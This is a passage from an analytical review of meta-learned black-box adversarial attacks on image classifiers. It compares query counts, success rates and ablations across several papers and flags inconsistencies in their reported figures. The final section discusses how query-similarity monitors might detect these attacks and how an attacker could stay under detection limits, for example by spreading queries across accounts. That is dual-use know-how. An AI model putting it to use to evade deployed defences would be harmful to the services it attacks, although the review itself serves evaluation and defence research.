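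The same effect could account for the Simulator Attack's apparent advantage over Bandits on adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-100, Bandits' success rate was 9.3 points higher. If the additional images took about 2,700 queries each on average, Bandits would average 1,318 on the rest, the same as the Simulator Attack. On TinyImageNet, the additional images would need to average about 3,300. Both figures are plausible for hard images with a limit of 10,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the additional images would need to average about 7,300, so the Simulator Attack probably saves some queries on the easier images there. Ma and colleagues describe the success rates as comparable, which is fair for the 2.5-point gap on CIFAR-10 but not for the gaps of 9.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.5 on TinyImageNet.

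The Simulator Attack beats Bandits in all six tests against the two input-cleaning defences. Its success rate is 3 to 19 points higher, and it uses about half as many queries per success. The query advantage is real, because the selection effect here works against the Simulator Attack, whose average includes more of the hard images.

Ma and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the Simulator Attack performs best of all the methods against ComDefend. NES succeeded on more images on all three datasets, by 26 percentage points on TinyImageNet. The supplement's claim that the Simulator Attack has the highest success rate throughout is also inconsistent with these figures. The Simulator Attack uses far fewer queries per success, so it suits an attacker who is limited to a few hundred queries per image. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, NES does slightly better on the two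 CIFAR datasets and far better on TinyImageNet.

### Why cleaning filters are easier than adversarial training

The generator experiments help explain this pattern. Yin and colleagues attacked four defended ImageNet classifiers. Two are WRN-50s, one of which compresses each image as a JPEG while the other adds a little random noise, which makes it hard for attackers to compare the scores of nearby images. The other two are ResNet-50s trained with fast versions of adversarial training. The table gives success rates and average queries per success, with the two adversarially trained models averaged together.

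| Base attack | Generator | JPEG compression | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | No | 13.2%, 5,682 | 76.6%, 3,880 | 19.6%, 7,345 |
| | Yes | 98.9%, 1,412 | 81.7%, 1,796 | 23.0%, 2,260 |
| SimBA-DCT | No | 14.3%, 4,688 | 10.5%, 608 | 49.1%, 748 |
| | Yes | 67.1%, 544 | 60.4%, 498 | 49.1%, 728 |
| Meta Attack | No | 8.0%, 3,516 | 11.7%, 2,449 | 54.6%, 4,724 |
| | Yes | 50.9%, 117 | 53.1%, 536 | 56.0%, 3,850 |
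| SignHunter | No | 100%, 121 | 89.4%, 133 | 88.8%, 1,016 |
| | Yes | 100%, 70 | 89.1%, 66 | 88.0%, 1,071 |
| Square Attack | No | 100%, 141 | 88.9%, 1,488 | 91.9%, 906 |
| | Yes | 100%, 58 | 90.7%, 307 | 91.9%, 795 |

JPEG compression stops NES, SimBA-DCT and Meta Attack almost completely, but it does nothing against SignHunter and Square Attack. The first three rely on small changes to the image, which compression can erase. SignHunter and Square Attack change pixel values by the full ε, and these changes survive compression. Meta Attack did just as badly in Ma and colleagues' tests on TinyImageNet, with success rates of 4.5% against ComDefend and 3.7% against Feature Distillation.

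The generator's perturbations start at a useful size, and on ImageNet they contain only low frequencies, which JPEG compression mostly preserves. Initialising NES with them raises its success rate from 13% to 99%. The cleaning filter leaves the classifier behind it unchanged, so an ordinarily trained surrogate is still a good guide to the classifier's weaknesses.

This may also be why the Simulator beats Bandits on cleaned inputs. Bandits compares two nearly identical probes, and a filter can remove or scramble the difference between them. The Simulator was trained on classifiers without a filter, so its outputs for the same probes should vary more smoothly, and the attack uses those outputs in four out of five steps. Ma and colleagues do not test this explanation.

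The generator helps much less against adversarially trained models. Starting from the generator reduced Square Attack's average query count by 8% and 17% on the two adversarially trained models, compared with 41% to 70% on the four undefended ImageNet targets. The adversarially trained models had the same ResNet-50 architecture as the surrogate, while the undefended targets all had different ones. Changing how the target was trained therefore reduced the generator's benefit far more than changing its architecture did. Robust classifiers are harder to attack from any starting point, which may explain some of the difference.

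### Matching the training regime

Meta Square Attack is the only one of these attacks whose source model was adversarially trained. It also gives the most consistent gains on adversarially trained targets, improving on all four robust models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at every budget. The selection effect cannot inflate these results, because Yatsura and colleagues report robust accuracy, which counts every image.

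Attackers may work best when they are trained on classifiers with the same training regime as their target. The Simulator's results also suggest this. On undefended CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet models, it succeeded about as often as Bandits or more often, and it fell behind only when the defence changed the classifier's training, through adversarial training or PCL. RobustBlack found that robust classifiers have similar gradients, which could explain why matching the regime would help.

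However, the comparison does not establish this. Ma and colleagues removed the ResNets from the Simulator's training for these tests, so it had fewer source models, and those were less like the target, at the same time as the regime changed. On CIFAR-10, the Simulator also failed more often than Bandits on most undefended models under the same ℓ∞ bound, so the defence does not fully explain its deficit on that dataset.

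Meta Square Attack may transfer well because its controllers take so little input. Although their only source model was robust, they also improved on the original schedule against undefended ImageNet classifiers, apart from the two small losses on Inception v3. How the source model was trained may matter little for a network that tracks success rates, but a great deal for one that imitates scores or proposes perturbations for a particular image.

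None of the four papers trains the same attack method on ordinary and on robust source models and then tests both versions on both kinds of target. That experiment would settle the question, and RobustBench already has enough robust CIFAR-10 classifiers to run it. The experiment should also test whether a mixture of source models works nearly as well as a matched set, because someone attacking a classifier may not know how it was trained.

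The tests also leave out defences that look for suspicious sequences of queries. Yatsura and colleagues suggest rejecting inputs when a series of them differ only slightly from one another. They expect this to stop most score-based attacks on individual images, including their own. Meta Attack's measurements and Bandits' paired probes would be just as easy to detect, and the Simulator makes fewer similar queries but still makes some. A generator is more likely to evade this defence because its first perturbation often succeeds.

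## What meta-training adds, what it costs, and what happens on re-testing

A learned attacker can save queries by using what its network learned offline from source models and by fitting that network to the target's outputs during the attack. If most of the saving comes from the fitting, the attacker can do without offline training and source models. Running the same attack with an untrained network separates the two effects.

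### The Simulator with and without training

Ma and colleagues ran this test with the untargeted ℓ2 attack on one CIFAR-10 target, PyramidNet-272. They compared three versions of the Simulator's ResNet-34, one that started from random weights, one with ordinary training on the recorded attacks, and one with meta-training. During the attack, each version adapted to the target's scores in the same way. All three versions and Bandits fooled the target on every image.

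| Version | Average queries | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, no network | 151 | 110 | not reported |
| Untrained network | 105 | 52 | 1,470 |
| Ordinary training | 102 | 52 | 1,374 |
| Meta-training | 92 | 52 | 834 |

The full attack uses 59 fewer queries per image than Bandits. The untrained network alone accounts for 46 of them, or 78%. Ordinary training saves three more, and meta-training another ten. The median query count falls from 110 to 52 with the untrained network, and neither kind of training lowers it further.

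Ma and colleagues say these results confirm that meta-training helps, but the benefit is small and may come from a few images. A saving of ten queries per image is 10,000 queries over the 1,000 test images, so saving 500 queries on each of 20 hard images would account for the whole benefit. The drop in the largest count, from 1,374 to 834, fits this explanation. The paper also reports no repeated runs. If the standard deviation of the counts is about equal to their average, which is common for such skewed data, chance alone would shift each average by about three queries, so ordinary training may have added nothing.

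It is surprising that an untrained network helps so much. One reason may be that it only has to score images almost identical to those it has just learned from. Bandits also moves the image a fixed distance along its running gradient estimate in every iteration, whatever the latest scores are, so while the Simulator supplies the scores, the image keeps moving in a direction that came largely from the target. Some of the saving may therefore come from taking more steps per query. Ma and colleagues did not include an attack that repeats those steps without a network, which would measure this effect.

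A pretrained classifier can still be useful, despite the small gain from ordinary training. On the same target, RGF averaged 216 queries, and P-RGF, its surrogate-guided version, averaged 64. The Simulator Attack uses only one slope of its network per iteration, which leaves most of what the network learned unused.

This is also an easy attack, with a large perturbation bound. An untrained network might do much worse in ℓ∞ or targeted attacks, where the Simulator has to stay accurate for longer. Ma and colleagues tracked the prediction error in a separate attack on WRN-28, and the meta-trained version had the lowest error in most iterations. They did not report query counts for the three versions on that target.

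### Meta Attack with and without training

Du and colleagues compared Meta Attack's trained network with a randomly initialised one on all three of their datasets. On average, the trained network had a 7% higher success rate, changed the images 16% less and used 30% fewer queries. They attribute the untrained network's many successes to fine-tuning, which has the same function as the inner loop of meta-training.

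Du and colleagues also tested two other versions on MNIST. The "ordinary autoencoder" has the same design but learned the gradients of a single classifier. The version with estimated gradients learned from four classifiers, whose gradients they estimated through queries without using the classifiers' weights. Each cell gives the success rate, the average ℓ2 change and the average number of queries.

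| Version | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91.2%, 1.96, 1,721 | 89.5%, 2.81, 3,040 |
| Ordinary autoencoder, one source model | 100%, 1.93, 1,899 | 100%, 2.80, 2,905 |
| Meta-trained | 100%, 1.78, 1,103 | 100%, 2.66, 1,971 |
| Meta-trained on estimated gradients | 100%, 1.77, 1,130 | 100%, 2.42, 2,105 |

Meta-training cuts queries by about 35% compared with no training, a much larger percentage reduction than in the Simulator test. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is less informative because the autoencoder learned from one classifier and the meta-trained network from several. The meta-trained network's advantage could therefore come from the additional classifiers rather than the training method. As printed, the meta-training is only joint training on those classifiers. Training both networks on the same classifiers would make the comparison fair.

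The attack's schedule also puts the untrained network at a disadvantage. Meta Attack takes its first measurement in the fifth iteration, so the untrained network first moves the image four times in arbitrary directions and then chooses arbitrary positions to measure. On MNIST, this wastes much of the first 256 measurement queries. An attacker with an untrained network would do better to measure first, so part of the 35% may reflect a schedule that suits only a trained network.

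In the earlier test where Du and colleagues swapped the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet attackers, training on the wrong dataset raised the number of queries by 4% to 12%. An untrained network would need about 43% more queries, if the 30% average saving from training holds for each dataset. So most of what the network learns offline seems to carry over between datasets, and fine-tuning alone does not explain the good transfer.

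The version with estimated gradients shows that an attacker doesn't need the weights of the source models, but it would be expensive if those models charged for queries. Estimating the gradient at every pixel of an MNIST image takes 1,568 queries, or about 63 million for 10,000 images and four classifiers.

The MNIST figures are also inconsistent within the paper. The main results give 749 queries for the untargeted attack and 1,299 for the targeted one, while the table above gives 1,103 and 1,971 for what Du and colleagues describe as the reported attack. The success rates and the sizes of the changes are almost identical, and the paper doesn't explain the difference in queries. With the higher figure, AutoZOOM needs 2.2 times as many queries as Meta Attack in the untargeted attack, rather than 3.2 times as many.

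### The generator with and without meta-training

In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, Yin and colleagues removed parts of their generator in turn and used each version to start Square Attack. The simplest version is the flow pre-trained on perturbations from projected gradient descent, without meta-training or fine-tuning. The next adds meta-training and fine-tuning on a fixed surrogate. The full version also fits the surrogate to the target's past outputs. Each cell gives the share of ImageNet images on which the first perturbation fooled the target, then the average number of queries. The first row comes from the paper's main results.

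| Start for Square Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own random stripes | not reported, 72.8 | not reported, 82.6 |
| Pre-trained flow | 35.2%, 48.6 | 46.1%, 39.1 |
| Meta-trained, fixed surrogate | 57.9%, 35.3 | 70.4%, 30.0 |
| Meta-trained, surrogate fitted to the target | 60.1%, 31.7 | 71.3%, 24.8 |

The pre-trained flow provides 59% of the total saving on ResNet-18 and 75% on VGG-16. Meta-training and fine-tuning on the surrogate together add 32% and 16%, and the target's outputs add 9% on both. This split is almost the reverse of the Simulator's, where fitting the network to the target provided most of the saving. The generator has to produce its first perturbation before the target has scored any altered version of the image, so it depends on offline training.

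The middle step combines three changes: training on the attack loss instead of on examples, using Reptile, and fine-tuning the generator on each image. The transfer tests in the same paper isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Without it, the meta-trained generator's first perturbation succeeded on 56.8% of images against ResNet-18 and 70.0% against VGG-16, so fine-tuning added only 1.1 and 0.4 points. Over all 16 combinations of pre-training attack and target, it added between 0 and 2.7 points, averaging about one.

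Reptile is supposed to find weights that improve greatly with a few steps of fine-tuning. Here those steps bring almost no improvement, so the gain from the meta-training stage probably comes mostly from the attack loss. Training the generator on the same loss, jointly over all images and without an inner loop, would test this, but Yin and colleagues did not report that experiment.

### The re-test of Meta Attack

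When Ma and colleagues re-ran Meta Attack as a baseline, it used 16 to 24 times as many queries as Bandits in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Meta Attack averaged between 930 and 2,359 queries, depending on the target model, while Bandits averaged between 54 and 151. In the original CIFAR-10 test, Meta Attack had used about a third as many queries as Bandits (1,583 against 4,491). For the ℓ2 tests, Ma and colleagues used the official code but trained the network on gradients from their own 14 source models instead of Du and colleagues' three.

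The perturbation bound probably explains most of the conflict. Du and colleagues set no fixed bound, and their attacks changed the images by about 0.34 on average. Ma and colleagues allowed a change of 4.6, more than 13 times as much. In their tests, Meta Attack needed a similar number of queries to before, but Bandits needed a thirtieth as many or fewer. When such large changes are allowed, even a crude gradient estimate soon produces a wrong prediction, so an attack gains little from using many queries to measure the gradient accurately.

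The ℓ∞ results support this explanation. Under the much tighter ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, Meta Attack used only 3.4 to 5.3 times as many queries as Bandits on the two CIFAR datasets. The gap might close or reverse at changes as small as those in the original paper, but Ma and colleagues did not test changes that small.

Meta Attack also needs a large minimum number of queries, because it has to finish each round of measurements before it can use the results. Reports of the round's size differ. Ma and colleagues criticise Meta Attack for using only the 128 largest gradient values, but Du and colleagues used 128 only on MNIST and 500 on the other datasets. In the settings listed for the re-test, the number is 125.

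Measuring 125 positions at two queries each should take 250 queries, but the median counts in the re-test suggest that only 125 were counted. All 16 medians for the untargeted CIFAR attacks are zero to four above a multiple of 130, which is 125 queries for a measurement plus one check in each of five iterations. The targeted attacks measure in every third iteration, and all 16 of their medians are zero to two above a multiple of 128, which is 125 queries plus three checks. Either the re-test used one query per position, or it counted each pair of queries as one. If it counted pairs, Meta Attack actually used nearly twice as many queries as reported.

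In the re-test, Meta Attack uses 130 queries per round, or 26 for each update to the image, while Bandits uses two per update. On seven of the eight CIFAR targets, Bandits used fewer queries on average than a single round of Meta Attack.

The smaller number of positions probably did not raise the query count, but it may have contributed to Meta Attack's frequent failures on TinyImageNet. Du and colleagues found that measuring fewer positions reduced both the number of queries and the success rate, though they did not test fewer than 350.

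Other groups also ran Meta Attack, and their results differ just as widely. For untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ bound of about 8/255, Feng and colleagues reported averages of 320 to 412 queries, Yin and colleagues 602 to 759, and Ma and colleagues 1,987 to 3,456. The highest average is more than ten times the lowest. The target models differed, but all were standard CIFAR-10 networks. Du and colleagues published only ℓ2 results, so the other groups could not have copied these figures from them, and each had to choose its own settings for ℓ∞.

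### What the offline stage costs

Training one Simulator took Ma and colleagues 72 hours on an NVIDIA V100 graphics card. They first had to record 30,000 attacks, which took six million queries to the source models. They needed six Simulators, one for each of the three datasets and another for each dataset in the tests on defended models. If all six took equally long, training took more than 400 hours in total.

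Training the source models adds to this unless the attacker can download them. The 14 networks for each CIFAR dataset took 2,840 passes over the training data in total, at 164 or 300 per network, and the 16 for TinyImageNet took 4,800 in total. Ma and colleagues note that the recorded attacks can use any images from the internet. However, training the source models requires labelled images in the target's classes.

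A rough calculation shows how many images an attacker must attack before meta-training saves money. If an hour on the graphics card costs one dollar, meta-training costs 72 dollars, which would have bought 30,000 queries at Clarifai's 2018 price of 2.40 dollars per thousand. On PyramidNet-272, meta-training saves 13 queries per image over an untrained network, so the attacker recovers the cost after about 2,300 images. The whole method saves 59 queries per image over Bandits, so the attacker recovers the cost after about 500. Neither figure includes the cost of the source models or of the computation during the attack, when the attacker has to keep fine-tuning a ResNet-34. Harder attacks take more queries, so the savings per image can be larger.

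Most of the generator's offline computation goes into making its pre-training data and training it. Each pre-training perturbation takes 50 gradient steps on the surrogate. If the attacker makes one for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, this takes 2.5 million backward passes, compared with 30,000 for Meta Attack's training data. But a single generator works with every base attack and target, whereas the Simulator works only with Bandits.

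### Independent comparisons

*Back in Black* surveys 20 black-box attacks from 2019 to 2021, including Meta Attack. It copies its numbers from the original papers and runs no attacks. Its main contribution is a way to decide whether two published success rates are comparable. For each attack, it records whether a success requires a wrong label, whether queries are limited, and whether the size of the change is limited. Two success rates are comparable only if these three conditions match, along with the norm, the bound and the classifier.

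By this standard, the survey's Meta Attack figures cannot be compared with most of the others. All its tables list Meta Attack as having no perturbation bound, but they differ on whether it had a query limit. On CIFAR-10, the survey lists 1,765 queries for Meta Attack and 131 for ZO-NGD, an attack that adds second-order information to its gradient estimates. But ZO-NGD's ℓ∞ bound of 0.1 allowed changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 5.5, while the changes Meta Attack made had an average ℓ2 length of 0.35.

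The figure of 1,765 also comes from the wrong row of Du and colleagues' table, the one for the network trained on the other dataset. The main attack had 94% success with 1,583 queries. For the targeted attack, the survey copies the main result. On MNIST, it uses 749 and 1,299, the lower of the two conflicting pairs.

Copied numbers may also not hold for other targets. For TREMBA, which searches the low-dimensional space inside a pre-trained generator, the survey lists an average of 27 queries against an ImageNet ResNet-34 and 443 for the targeted version, both with over 99% success. Yin and colleagues retrained TREMBA with their single ResNet-50 surrogate, under the same ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. It then averaged 160 to 1,233 queries on four other targets, and its targeted success rate fell to 13% on Inception v3. Changing the source and target models affected the results more here than most reported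 improvements do.

The table compares attacks on CIFAR-10 in the setting that most groups used, an untargeted attack under an ℓ∞ bound of about 8/255. Each range covers the average query counts on different target models. Two rows come from the 2026 paper on RIBA, the reinforcement-learning attack that trains a new agent for each image.

| Attack | Trained offline | Average queries | Who ran it |
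|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | No | 391 to 1,015 | Ma and colleagues, re-run |
| Simulator Attack | Yes | 248 to 779 | Ma and colleagues, their own attack |
| Square Attack | No | 166 to 342 | Yin and colleagues, re-run |
| Square Attack | No | 147, one target | RIBA's developers, apparently re-run |
| RIBA | No | 107, one target | RIBA's developers, their own attack |
| CG-Attack, three source models | Yes | 30 to 82 | Feng and colleagues, their own attack |
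| CG-Attack, one source model | Yes | 94 to 386 | Yin and colleagues, re-run |
| Square Attack with the generator | Yes | 30 to 58 | Yin and colleagues, their own attack |

The success rates in the table are all above 96%. The targets differ between papers, so small differences mean little. Still, Square Attack, which has no training, needed fewer queries on every target than the Simulator Attack did on three of its four. Ma and colleagues cite Square Attack but did not include it in their experiments, so their results show that meta-training improves Bandits but not whether it beats the best attack without training.

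Offline training still helps when the attacker uses it to find a good starting perturbation. Yin and colleagues ran Square Attack with and without the generator on the same targets. With the generator, it averaged 30 to 58 queries, fewer than any untrained attack in the table.

The 2026 results do not show a large improvement among attacks without training, since RIBA averaged more queries than Square Attack on Inception v3 and the vision transformer. RIBA's developers report an average of 221 queries for Square Attack on Inception v3, compared with 197 in the original paper, so they seem to have rerun it.

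### Few queries can still look suspicious

If a service rejects series of nearly identical images, as Yatsura and colleagues suggest, the number of similar images it accepts matters more than the average number of queries.

A service that blocks customers after ten nearly identical images would block the Simulator Attack during its warm-up, when it sends 20 probes to the target before its network supplies any scores. In the ℓ2 attack, the image moves by 0.1 per iteration, so all 20 probes are within about 1.0 of the original. On a CIFAR-10 image, that is an average change of less than 5 levels per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. Meta-training would not help, because it saves queries only after the warm-up.

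Meta Attack sends 1,000 images in its first round of measurements on CIFAR-10. Each differs from the current image in a single pixel value, so they would be very easy to recognise as near-copies.

None of these three papers on learned attackers reports a test against such a monitor. Du and colleagues tested no defences, and the defended models in the other two papers, including the one that adds random noise, handle each image separately. It is therefore unknown how far a monitor would lower the success rates in the tables above, or whether meta-training could teach an attacker to choose probes that look less alike.

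The generator is the most likely to avoid detection because its first perturbation often succeeds. The attacker also sends the clean image to adapt the surrogate, so a successful attack can involve just two similar inputs. A service that blocked customers for sending two similar images would also block people who upload the same photograph twice. When the first perturbation fails, Square Attack continues the search, and the averages for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 imply about 80 queries for each such image. To stay below the limit, an attacker would have to give up on those images or spread the queries over several accounts.
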